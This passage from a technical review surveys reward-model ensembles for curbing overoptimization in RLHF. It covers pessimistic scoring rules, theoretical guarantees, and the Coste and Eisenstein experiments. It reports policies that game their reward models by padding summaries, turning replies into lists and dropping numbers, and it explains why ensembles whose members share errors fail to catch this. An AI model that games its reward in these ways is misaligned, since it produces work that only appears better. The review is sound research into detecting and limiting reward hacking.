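The rules give nearly the same score when $\beta$ is large. At $\beta = 0.25$, the variance rule gives the suspect reply −7, far below −3, the lowest score any member gives it. The exact formula can't go below the lowest score, because its value is an average of the members' scores plus a term that is never negative. Hahami and colleagues illustrate the problem with an ensemble split the same way, in which eight of ten members rate a response highly and two flag it. They observe that no distribution over the members' scores could justify a value below the lowest of them.

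They also suggest setting the adversary's $\beta$ equal to the weight on the KL penalty in RLHF, so that the variance weight no longer needs tuning. They do this for simplicity and acknowledge that the two numbers have different roles. This choice of $\beta$ can produce extreme values. The cautious reinforcement-learning runs in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used a KL weight of 0.01, for which the formula gives a variance weight of 50 and a score of −199 for the suspect reply. In the same paper, the variance weight that worked best for best-of-n was 0.5.

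### The optimistic version

The same mathematics can also turn uncertainty into a bonus. In an approach called control as inference, one shifts the rewards so that the highest possible reward is zero, and treats $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that a response with reward $r$ is "optimal". Averaging this probability over the uncertain reward and applying Bayes' rule gives an effective reward of

$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}}=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big],$$

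which is never below the mean. At $\beta=1$, it gives the suspect reply 1.78 and the decoy 3.42, so the decoy gains most from the two models that it fools. Hahami and colleagues describe this as the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward model when nobody is worried about robustness.

That conclusion depends on the unusual definition of "optimal". Averaging the ordinary RLHF objective over the possible rewards gives the plain mean as the combined score, because the objective is linear in the reward. So uncertainty alone does not justify a penalty, as Filan objected in the case of the robot and the lava. The penalty comes from the imagined adversary, and the best reason to imagine one is that training searches for responses with high scores, so the errors it finds are mostly overestimates.

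### Five members are few

All the formulas depend on the distribution $p$, and a typical ensemble provides three to ten samples from it. For normally distributed scores, the relative error of a variance estimated from $K$ members is $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, which is 71% for five members and 47% for ten. Reducing it to 10% would take about 200 members. With so few members, the choice of divisor also matters. Hahami and colleagues divide the sum of squares by $K-1$ instead of $K$, which raises the suspect reply's variance from 4.0 to 4.44 and lowers its score at weight 0.5 from −1.0 to −1.22.

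Small ensembles can also miss disagreement between reward models. If one in five of the reward models that a developer might have trained would give the suspect reply a low score, an ensemble of five includes none of these about a third of the time, and then all five members give the reply +2. The exact formula's score is therefore too high on average when the ensemble is small. Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because the higher terms in the series are even harder to estimate. Their example shows that this is safe only when $\beta$ is not small compared with the spread of the scores.

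They report no experiments. They take the success of the variance rule in earlier work as a sign that real ensembles have fairly symmetric scores with a single peak, but acknowledge that the rule could also have succeeded because a tuned weight compensated for badly calibrated members. They add that the variance helps only if it tracks epistemic uncertainty. The adversary can only move probability between scores that some member gave, so when all ten members overrate a response, the formula offers no protection at any $\beta$.

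### What pessimism can guarantee

Statistical theory provides a separate argument for caution, and it needs no adversary. Suppose $L(y)$ is a lower bound on the true reward $r^*(y)$ of every response, and a system returns the response $\hat y$ with the highest lower bound. If $y^*$ is the best response, then $r^*(\hat y)\ge L(\hat y)\ge L(y^*)$, and so

$$r^*(y^*)-r^*(\hat y)\;\le\; r^*(y^*)-L(y^*).$$

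The loss is at most the amount by which the bound underrates the best response. If the best response is worth 3 and its lower bound is 2.4, the system loses at most 0.6, however uncertain the other estimates are. If a system instead returns the response with the highest estimate, one large overestimate can make it choose a much worse response. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that a learner that trusts its estimates needs data on every option, while a pessimistic one can compete with any policy that the data cover well. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes a drawback of pessimism, which is that the policy avoids thinly covered regions even where the true value might be high.

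Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved a guarantee of this kind for learned rewards. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum $\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$ of $d$ known features, which in a language model would be the output of the network below its last layer. Labellers choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. From $n$ comparisons, the method computes the best-fitting weights $\hat\theta$ and the matrix

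$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\phi(x_i,y_{i1})-\phi(x_i,y_{i0})\big)\big(\phi(x_i,y_{i1})-\phi(x_i,y_{i0})\big)^\top,$$

which records the directions in which the compared responses differed. The weights that remain plausible form an ellipsoid around $\hat\theta$, narrow in the directions that labellers compared often. The cautious score of a response is its lowest score under any plausible weights. For a single prompt, and with $\Sigma$ invertible, this is

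$$\hat\theta^\top z-b\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z},\qquad z=\phi(x,y)-v,$$

where $b$ sets the size of the ellipsoid and $v$ is a reference vector. This is a worst-case rule over infinitely many reward functions, but it has the form of a mean minus a multiple of a standard deviation.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}\;\sqrt{z_*^\top\Sigma^{-1}z_*},$$

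where $z_*$ is the average of $z$ over the best policy's responses. Four times as many comparisons halve the first factor. The constant $\gamma$ shrinks exponentially as the range of possible rewards grows, so the bound is weak when rewards can be large. The second factor is small if labellers often compared responses that differed in the direction of $z_*$. Zhu and colleagues also show that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor for problems with a given level of coverage.

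By contrast, in a problem with only four possible actions, a policy that trusts the best-fitting reward loses at least 0.1 on average for any number of comparisons $n$ above 1, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. This failure can happen when an action stays rare as the dataset grows. Suppose an action appears in about one comparison however large the dataset is, and is truly worth one point less than its rival. It still wins that comparison 27% of the time, and the best fit then rates it as highly as the model permits. Simulations of the four-action problem, with 10 to 500 comparisons and 100 repetitions at each size, agreed with the proof.

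The reference vector $v$ addresses another form of the offset problem. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). They differ only in the second feature, so comparing them gives no information about the weight of the first, and without a reference vector the penalty for the first response can be arbitrarily large. Subtracting the second response's features from both removes the shared part and makes the penalty modest. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as $v$.

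### How far the guarantees reach

The proof requires the true reward to be one of the candidates. Otherwise the ellipsoid can shrink around the wrong weights, as the posterior did in Mindermann and colleagues' quadratic-reward test. The theory also assumes that the features stay fixed, whereas developers usually train the whole network. For rewards that are nonlinear in their parameters, Zhu and colleagues obtain a bound with an extra error term that remains even with unlimited data. They cannot apply their algorithm directly to neural networks, so they propose the KL penalty as one practical substitute. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, that penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, even though the comparisons came from the starting policy.

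Later work relaxes parts of this set-up. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies a lower confidence bound to best-of-n and bounds the loss, using an approximation that becomes accurate as the data grow. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) builds pessimism into the reward model itself and concludes that reward hacking will not happen if the data cover a good policy and the true reward is in the model class. Nobody can check the second condition for human preferences.

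The closest result to an actual ensemble comes from Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They split the preference pairs into parts and train one policy on each by direct alignment. Each policy's implied reward for a response grows with the log of the ratio of the response's probability under that policy to its probability under the starting model. Scoring a response by its lowest implied reward therefore favours responses that every member makes more likely than the starting model did. To remove the offsets, they subtract each member's average implied reward on the same prompt, computed from pairs that the member did not train on. Their guarantee requires the data to cover only the target policy, and it holds without knowing which model wrote the responses.

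The proof covers only a finite table of prompts and responses, where data on one entry reveals nothing about the others. It requires about $3.5\log(|X||A|^2/\delta)$ members for $|X|$ prompts and $|A|$ possible responses, or 43 members for 100 prompts with ten responses each at 95% confidence. Barla and colleagues advise using the smallest number that keeps the estimate pessimistic, since each additional member leaves less data for the others. In their tests on language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, two or three members were enough. Ordinary direct alignment improved for a few passes over the data and then got worse, while the ensemble's results rose and levelled off. On two of the models, more members made the results worse. The theorem does not explain the ensemble's success, because its data requirement grows with the square of the number of possible responses, which is enormous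 for a language model.

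## Two tests of reward-model ensembles in RLHF (2023)

Late in 2023, two groups trained language models against ensembles of reward models and reached different conclusions. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues reported that combining five reward models by a cautious rule practically eliminates overoptimization. Two months later, Eisenstein and colleagues reported that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because the members share some of their mistakes.

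### Five copies of one pretrained model

Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, in which a large gold reward model takes the place of people. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the earlier AlpacaFarm project had trained it on human preferences. The policy and the proxy reward models were built from Pythia, a family of open language models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion.

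The starting policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the group labelled the one with the higher gold-model score as preferred. Human labellers agree with one another only about 60 to 75% of the time, so the group also made a noisy version of the data by mislabelling a quarter of the pairs. If such errors fall at random, the training loss is lowest when the reward model gives the better response a 75% probability of being preferred. That corresponds to a score gap of $\ln 3$, about 1.1, even when one response is far better than the other. With the scores of good and bad responses so close together, a moderate error in one network can rank a bad response first. This is probably why the group found best-of-n overoptimization hard to see until they added noise.

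Each ensemble had five members, all fine-tuned from the same pretrained model on the same data, including the wrong labels. The members differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. The year before, Gleave and Irving had blamed this kind of similarity for their weak results, even though they trained each member on a different selection of the data.

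For the best-of-n test, the group drew up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 hours on a high-end GPU. With 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. (The paper's abstract gives the maximum as 70%.) When the labels were noisy, the mean rule overoptimized, but the worst-case rule and the variance-penalty rule, with a weight of 0.5, did not.

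Win rates are easier to interpret than percentage gains in gold score, which depend on where the score's zero lies. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensemble's choice beat a single model's choice on about 58% of prompts, and the three rules differed by half a percentage point. The mean rule's overoptimization therefore barely lowered its win rate. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the mean won 72.3% of the time and the variance penalty 73.8%.

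The five reward models also gave different results when the researchers optimized against each alone. Among the 44-million-parameter models trained on clean labels, optimizing against the one with the highest loss on held-out comparisons did not lead to overoptimization, while optimizing against others with lower loss did. A developer who chose the model with the lowest held-out loss could therefore have chosen a worse one to optimize against.

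### A KL penalty one twentieth the size

Over 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard RLHF algorithm, the ensemble's worst-case and variance-penalty rules reduced overoptimization but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed the rest without a notable loss of gold score. A policy trained on a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to stop overoptimizing, which lowered its gold score considerably.

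A later result suggests why a policy can use a weak KL penalty only with a more accurate reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) starts from the known solution to the RLHF objective, in which the best possible policy gives a response a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the KL penalty coefficient. If the reward model overrates a response by $N$, the error multiplies that response's weight by $e^{N/\lambda}$. An error of 0.05 multiplies it by about 1.3 when $\lambda = 0.2$, but by about 148 when $\lambda = 0.01$. Actual training stops well short of this ideal policy, so the real effect is smaller, but a weaker penalty still amplifies reward errors more.

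Coste and colleagues also found that when the policy trained on the mean of noisy reward models, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold during training. With a variance penalty of weight 0.1, it grew by only about 20%. So even five nearly identical reward models disagreed more as the policy changed, and without the penalty the policy moved towards outputs on which they disagreed.

Measured by win rate, caution helped more in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n. With noisy labels and the smallest proxies, a policy trained on the ensemble mean beat one trained on a single reward model 50.8% of the time, effectively a tie, while a policy trained with the variance penalty beat the single-model policy 59.0% of the time. With the largest proxies, the figures were 56.2% and 63.1%.

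The findings also held under several changes to the set-up. The ensembles kept their advantage with 35% label noise, and their gold scores stayed level when the group extended training to 10,000 steps. Ensembles of three models did noticeably worse than ensembles of four, but adding a fifth model helped little. Most reasonable weights on the variance worked.

The sample responses are more mixed. One prompt asked for the closest airport to Seattle. The policy trained on a single reward model named Seattle-Tacoma, then repeated that it was a major hub and a popular destination until the response ended. The policies trained with cautious rules named the same airport without the repetition, but they put it 43 miles from the city and 70 miles east of it, when it is about 14 miles south. Cautious training removed the padding that single reward models encouraged but not the invented facts, perhaps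 because none of the reward models could detect a wrong distance.

### Twenty-five reward models from five pretraining runs

Eisenstein and colleagues tested Gleave and Irving's conjecture that such ensemble members are too alike. They pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The versions differed only in random seed, which determined their starting weights and which part of a large collection of web text each one saw. They then fine-tuned each version five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

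Two of the three tasks used human preferences, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between replies from a helpful assistant. In the third, the policy summarized news articles and earned reward for staying consistent with the source, as judged by reward models trained to predict whether one text follows from another.

An ensemble of five could now contain members with different pretraining seeds, or members that shared a pretraining seed and differed only in fine-tuning. The first kind takes five times as much pretraining compute, and the group released all 15 pretrained models so that others would not have to repeat the training.

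The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, their accuracy on the Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their differences appeared when one of them chose among the policy's responses. The table gives the average score of the summary that a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked from n samples, as scored by that model and by other reward models trained on the same comparisons.

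| n | The model that chose | Others with the same pretraining seed | Others with different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 2.16 | 2.00 | 1.81 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

When a reward model chose the best of 64 sampled summaries instead of taking a single sample, its score for the summary rose by 2.21. The gain was 89% as large when scored by reward models with the same pretraining seed, and 76% as large when scored by models with different pretraining seeds. Using the largest reward models instead of the smallest did not close the gap.

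Two 3-billion-parameter reward models with different pretraining seeds picked the same summary out of 64 for 26% of posts, while models that shared a pretraining seed and differed only in fine-tuning seed did so for 43%. At 220 million parameters, the figures were 30% and 59%. Changing only the fine-tuning seed therefore produced more disagreement in larger models, though still less than changing the pretraining seed. During reinforcement learning, the reward models increasingly disagreed about how to rank the policy's summaries, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining seeds.

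### What different pretraining seeds bought

Eisenstein and colleagues fine-tuned a larger T5 model on the same data to judge the final responses, and measured how often it scored a response above one from the starting policy. On Reddit summaries with the largest reward models and best-of-64, the win rate was 90% for ensembles with different pretraining seeds, 87.3% for ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds, and 85.3% for single reward models. On assistant replies with best-of-32, the corresponding win rates were 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9%.

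These win rates all use the mean rule, and the more cautious rules did not improve them. For the ensemble with different pretraining seeds, the worst-case rule lowered the win rate on summaries from 90% to 88.3%, and subtracting one standard deviation lowered it to 89.5%. The cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only with the smallest reward models, where subtracting one standard deviation gave 73.1%, compared with 72.1% for the mean. The group suggested that variance may be a bigger problem in small models.

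Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did, and overoptimization became visible. The group trained a separate policy for each weight $\lambda$ on the KL penalty, running each for 20,000 steps, roughly to convergence. The table gives the average reward from the larger T5 model for the resulting summaries when the ensembles used the mean rule.

| Reward-model size | $\lambda$ | Single model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
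|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| 220 million | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 770 million | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |

With the smallest reward models, every policy got worse when the KL penalty $\lambda$ fell from 0.03 to 0.01. Reward dropped by 1.33 for single models and by 0.47 for ensembles with different pretraining seeds. With the middle size, only those ensembles still improved at 0.01. At 3 billion parameters, the two kinds of ensemble scored 2.36 and 2.37 at 0.01, and single models scored 1.73. Policies trained with the same $\lambda$ can end up at different distances from the starting model, but ensembles with different pretraining seeds also did better than the rest in a plot of reward against KL divergence.

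Caution had no consistent effect here either. On assistant replies with the smallest reward models and $\lambda = 0.025$, subtracting the standard deviation raised the reward from 0.04 to 0.24 for the ensemble whose members had different fine-tuning seeds, but lowered it from 1.22 to 0.64 for the ensemble whose members had different pretraining seeds.

### Lists, padding and missing numbers

Average scores do not show how a policy achieved them, so Eisenstein and colleagues also read the outputs and counted features that had changed. They did this with individual 770-million-parameter reward models and with the mean of five such models that had different pretraining seeds.

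- Assistant replies turned into lists. About 8% of the replies in the preference data had a list format, whether labellers had preferred or rejected them. After reinforcement learning the share was about 50% for the ensemble.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the post. Labellers had preferred summaries that were slightly longer and copied slightly more, and training amplified both habits far beyond anything in the data.
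- News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and dropped numbers. A summary that omits how many people a court charged cannot get the number wrong.

Policies trained on the individual members changed in much the same ways, so averaging the members could not prevent these changes. The result for lists is less clear than the others, because only three of the five policies reached about 50%. The group ran this analysis only with the mean, so it is unknown whether a worst-case rule would have limited the lists.

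Ensembles helped least on the news summaries, where the two kinds did about equally well. The group thinks this is because brevity is an easy way to avoid factual errors, so every reward model led the policy to write short summaries.

### Why five models can make the same mistake

Reward models are least reliable on the kind of text that training leads to. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared responses that a policy produced during RLHF with responses from the starting model, and sorted them by whether the preference data gave any support to each next token. The proxy reward model picked the same winner as the gold model on 75.91% of supported pairs but on only 58.10% of unsupported pairs, which is not far above guessing. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on.

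The members of an ensemble should disagree about such responses, which would flag them. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two answers but underestimate it far from the training data. For example, suppose the preferred summaries in the training data were slightly longer, and each of five reward models learned to reward length, adding 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 points for every 100 extra words.

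| Extra words | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Variance penalty, weight 0.5 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| 500 | 5.0 | 4.29 | 4.75 | 4.0 |

The spread grows with length, but the score grows faster, so every rule rewards padding. The variance penalty grows with the square of the length, so it eventually makes the score fall, but only after 5,000 extra words. The disagreement even shrinks when it is measured by the members' predictions of which summary a labeller would prefer. At 100 extra words, the members give the longer summary a 69% to 77% chance of being preferred. At 500, they all give it more than 98%, so an uncertainty measure based on these predictions would be very low.

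Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the limit in general terms. Leave aside constant offsets and write member $j$'s score as the true quality $q$ plus an error $c$ that all members share and an error $u_j$ of its own. If these errors are independent, then for $J$ members

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u),$$

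where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores. The shared error appears only in the first equation, and the number of members does not reduce it. If both variances are 1, a single model's error has variance 2, five models bring it down to 1.2, and no number of models brings it below 1.

A developer cannot work out the members' shared error from their scores alone. Let $h$ be the reward that all the members give for padding, measured from its average. This reward is part of the true quality if people like padding and part of the shared error if they don't, but the scores are the same in both cases. Telling the cases apart takes outside evidence, such as a new human judgement.

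Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a more encouraging theorem, but it assumes that the reward models have no shared error. If a developer draws $n$ reward models independently from a process whose average is the true reward, the policy trained on their mean approaches the one trained on the true reward at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$. Five models would cut the typical error to about 45% of a single model's. The group leaves systematic bias for future work. If the models share a bias, their average converges just as fast to the wrong reward.

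### Where the shared errors come from

Pretraining is one source of biases that ensemble members can share. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Reward models built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama favoured words about individual achievement, such as "freedom". The difference persisted when the group trained reward models on both with identical data and settings, and it also appeared in the pretrained models before any preference training. Five reward models all built on Llama would presumably share its bias, so disagreement among them would not reveal it.

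Reward models can also get shared biases from the preference data, and *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) presents evidence that the data can matter more than the pretrained model. It tests whether text added at the start of an input changes which response a reward model favours. The pretrained models had distinct biases before reward training but similar ones after it. Varying the base model would do little for an ensemble here, because training on the same data made the members' biases similar.

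The two findings may be compatible. Preference data contain few one-word answers about the greatest thing ever, so how a reward model scores them must depend on something else. When the data consistently favour a feature, every ensemble member can learn to favour it. The results from Google only partly fit this explanation. The labels slightly favoured longer and more extractive summaries, but lists were equally common among preferred and rejected replies, so the reward models must have learned to favour lists from something other than their frequency.

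### An evaluator trained on the same data

Shared errors also affect the measurement. Eisenstein and colleagues' larger T5 evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models it checked. If those comparisons slightly favour long summaries, the evaluator can learn that preference too and count padded summaries as an improvement. In the notation above, an evaluator that shares the error $c$ measures quality as $q + c$, so subtracting its score from the ensemble's cancels the shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in an evaluator has the opposite effect. It looks like an error common to all the members, so it makes an ensemble appear worse than it is.

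To check for this, Eisenstein and colleagues also asked PaLM 2, a larger Google language model that had not seen the preference data, to compare responses. They showed it each pair in both orders, collected eight answers per order, and used the majority. Because this took a lot of compute, they did it only for the largest reward models. PaLM 2 also rated ensembles above single models on both preference tasks. But in reinforcement learning, the win rates from PaLM 2 fell more often than the T5 scores as the policy moved away from its starting point, which showed that the T5 evaluator had missed some of the reward hacking.

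The same weakness affects a 2022 experiment that Eisenstein and colleagues discuss. Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of their preference data, optimized a policy against one, and scored it with the other. The second model's scores fell behind the first's as the policy changed. Both reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data, so the gap between their scores may have understated the reward hacking.

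### The two designs side by side

| | Cambridge and University College London | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | 7-billion-parameter gold model, with a quarter wrong in some runs | People |
| Labelled responses | Written by the starting policy | Mostly written by other systems |
| Members differ in | Fine-tuning seed | Fine-tuning seed, or pretraining seed |
| Largest n in best-of-n | 12,500 | 32 or 64 |
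| Reinforcement learning | 3,000 steps, scores traced during one run | 20,000 steps, a separate run for each KL weight |
| Evaluation | The gold model that gave the labels | Larger model trained on the same data, PaLM 2, and counts of features in the outputs |

The two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions. In both, ensembles beat single reward models in best-of-n and in reinforcement learning, and a KL penalty remained useful. Without that penalty, the ensembles in the Cambridge experiments did not eliminate overoptimization in reinforcement learning.

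Some of the design differences cannot explain the remaining disagreement because they should have made the Google ensembles more successful. Those ensembles had more varied members, and the Cambridge group searched much harder in best-of-n. Other differences could plausibly explain the disagreement, but neither group isolated them, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

The two set-ups probably produced different kinds of error. A small proxy model trained on a gold model's labels, some of them randomly wrong, makes many errors of its own, which averaging or cautious scoring can reduce. Human labels also contain biases, such as a mild preference for length, that every member of the ensemble learns. A gold model that has learned the same bias counts it as correct, so the Cambridge design could not have detected it. The Google group found the lists and missing numbers by looking at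 the outputs.

The source of the labelled responses may also matter. The Cambridge reward models were trained on pairs of responses written by the starting policy, so reinforcement learning began with the kind of responses they had seen in training. In Google's preference data, the assistant replies came from a different model with 52 billion parameters, so the reward models had to extrapolate from the start.

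Eisenstein and colleagues give training length as another reason. Coste and colleagues measured the gold score at each KL divergence during a single run, but a longer run might have found a policy with more reward at the same divergence. The short run would then understate how much a policy can exploit the reward model. The ensembles' scores held steady when Coste and colleagues extended training to 10,000 steps, which partly answers this objection, but the extension covered only one proxy size and one KL weight.

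The two groups also got different results with the ensemble mean. Optimizing against it led to overoptimization in the noisy Cambridge runs, but at Google it was usually the best method or close to it. The Cambridge proxies that showed the problem had 44 million parameters, a fifth as many as the smallest Google reward models, and the Google group saw a slight benefit from conservative aggregation only with its smallest models. Conservative aggregation may therefore help mainly when the individual reward models are poor.

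### Later tests with more varied members

Few later experiments repeat either design, but several address the same question with other kinds of ensemble. Afrin and Shihab formed all 31 panels from five learned judges and had each panel choose among up to 32 answers to grade-school mathematics problems, where a correct answer is easy to verify. The chosen answer's score overstated its quality by 0.107 less with the panel of five than with single judges, but the share of correct choices rose by only 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

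No rule tested was reliably better than the plain mean at picking correct answers. With the full panel and 32 answers, the mean picked a correct one for 12 of the 120 test problems and the worst-case rule for 13. The test had little chance of showing a difference, because the small model that wrote the answers solved only about 3% of the problems, and most problems had no correct answer to pick. The result is still consistent with the Google results, which also found the mean hard to beat.

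The same work estimates how many independent judges would be as accurate as a given panel. If the errors of $J$ judges have equal variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, their mean is as accurate as that of $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent judges. In earlier experiments with four judges, this came to about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be less accurate than two independent judges.

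*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used an ensemble of models from four developers, which differed in much more than a random seed. It trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve grade-school mathematics problems. The reward was the average log-probability with which four models answered "Yes" when asked to evaluate a solution. Three were frozen models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral, and the fourth was the policy itself. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator, and accuracy improved at first, but with further training accuracy fell while the average reward kept rising. This may be partly because the policy could directly influence a quarter of its reward by changing its own judgements. The experiment only averaged the four scores, so it did not test a cautious rule for combining them.

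Both 2023 studies kept their reward models fixed while the policy trained. Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would help as much when developers keep retraining the reward model on fresh labels, as Christiano and colleagues had done for robots. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) examines repeated retraining, again using a gold model for evaluation. Overoptimization shrank from round to round as the reward model came closer to the gold model, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds and some overoptimization always remained. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, though it limited how far optimization could go.

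## Cheaper ensembles and single models that report their own uncertainty (2023 to 2026)

Five reward models take five times as much compute to train and run as one, and five times as much memory. At two bytes per weight, a reward model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes, so five take up about 70. Reinforcement learning has to run all five on every response. Varying the pretraining seed, which helped most in Google's experiments, adds a pretraining run for each member. Since late 2023, researchers have proposed several designs that avoid much of this extra compute and memory. The table compares them for an ensemble of k members.

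| Design | What each member has of its own | Runs of the network per response |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward models | Every weight | k |
| Low-rank adapters | Up to about 1% of the weights | k |
| Several heads on one network | The last layer | 1 |
| Averaged weights | Nothing once training is over | 1 |
| Bayesian linear head | No members, only one head and a matrix | 1 |

### Adapters on a shared network

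Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the weights of a pretrained network fixed and trains a small correction to them. If a layer's weights form a $d \times d$ matrix $W$, the corrected layer uses $W + BA$, where $A$ is $r \times d$, $B$ is $d \times r$, and $r$ is much smaller than $d$. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 16$, $W$ has about 16.8 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ together have about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. Ensemble members can share $W$ and keep only their own $A$ and $B$.

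Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, trained five such adapters. They found the resulting uncertainty estimates unsatisfactory and suspected that the members were too alike. To push them apart, they stack the members' $A$ matrices into one tall matrix $\mathbf A$ and add a bonus to the training objective:

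$$\lambda\,\frac{\|\mathbf A\|_*}{\|\mathbf A\|_F}.$$

The nuclear norm $\|\mathbf A\|_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is large when the rows point in many independent directions. Dividing by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, keeps the bonus from growing just because the weights get larger. For two members with one row each, the ratio is 1 if both rows are (1, 0) and about 1.41 if the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

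The bonus acts on the members' weights, so it does not guarantee that their scores differ. The preference loss applies only to the members' average score. If one member rates the preferred response 3 points above its rival and another rates it 1 point below, the average gap is 1, and the loss is the same as if both members gave a gap of 1. The members can therefore disagree a lot on familiar responses, whereas separately trained members each have to fit the labels.

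The table gives the share of held-out comparisons on which each reward model agreed with the label.

| Training method | 350 million parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One model, all weights trained | 69.4% | 68.5% |
| Five adapters | 69.7% | 71.0% |
| Five adapters with the bonus | 69.7% | 72.0% |

Zhai and colleagues also report calibration errors, which measure the gap between predicted preference probabilities and how often labellers made the predicted choice. These errors are all close to 0.5, which is implausibly large for models with about 70% accuracy. They probably result from how the group rescaled the scores before measuring.

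In the summarization test, a 1.3-billion-parameter policy was trained against the smaller reward models. A 6-billion-parameter gold model supplied both the labels and the evaluation. With plain adapters, disagreement rose quickly until the KL divergence reached about 50. After that, it barely separated good summaries from those of an overoptimized policy. With the bonus, disagreement kept rising as the KL divergence grew.

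Training on the mean reward of the diverse adapters still led to clear overoptimization. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean removed it across four random seeds and raised the gold score, although the proxy score fell. This agrees with the Cambridge results. Neither set of results shows how the method handles errors in human labels, because the labels came from a gold model.

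The trained parameters of the whole ensemble amount to only 4.53% of the parameters in the smaller reward model and 1.25% of those in the larger one, so the ensemble uses about as much memory as a single model. But each adapter changes the calculation inside the network, so scoring a response still takes five runs. Zhai and colleagues note that computing the nuclear norm slows training, and that the penalty may discourage good responses that lie just outside the data.

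### Several heads, or several models averaged into one

Ensemble members can also avoid repeated training runs by sharing the whole network except the last layer. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, put three linear heads on one 1.3-billion-parameter network, fine-tuned everything together, and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. The policy was the same size, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model served as the gold standard. They trained on the instructions the Cambridge group had used and extended reinforcement learning to 15 passes over the data to provoke overoptimization.

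With a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell. The three-headed model avoided much of the fall and, averaged over three seeds, reached a gold score similar to that of three separate reward models. Training the three separate models took nine passes over the preference data, three for each, while the three-headed model took one. Ahmed and colleagues show these results as curves and do not quantify the remaining gap.

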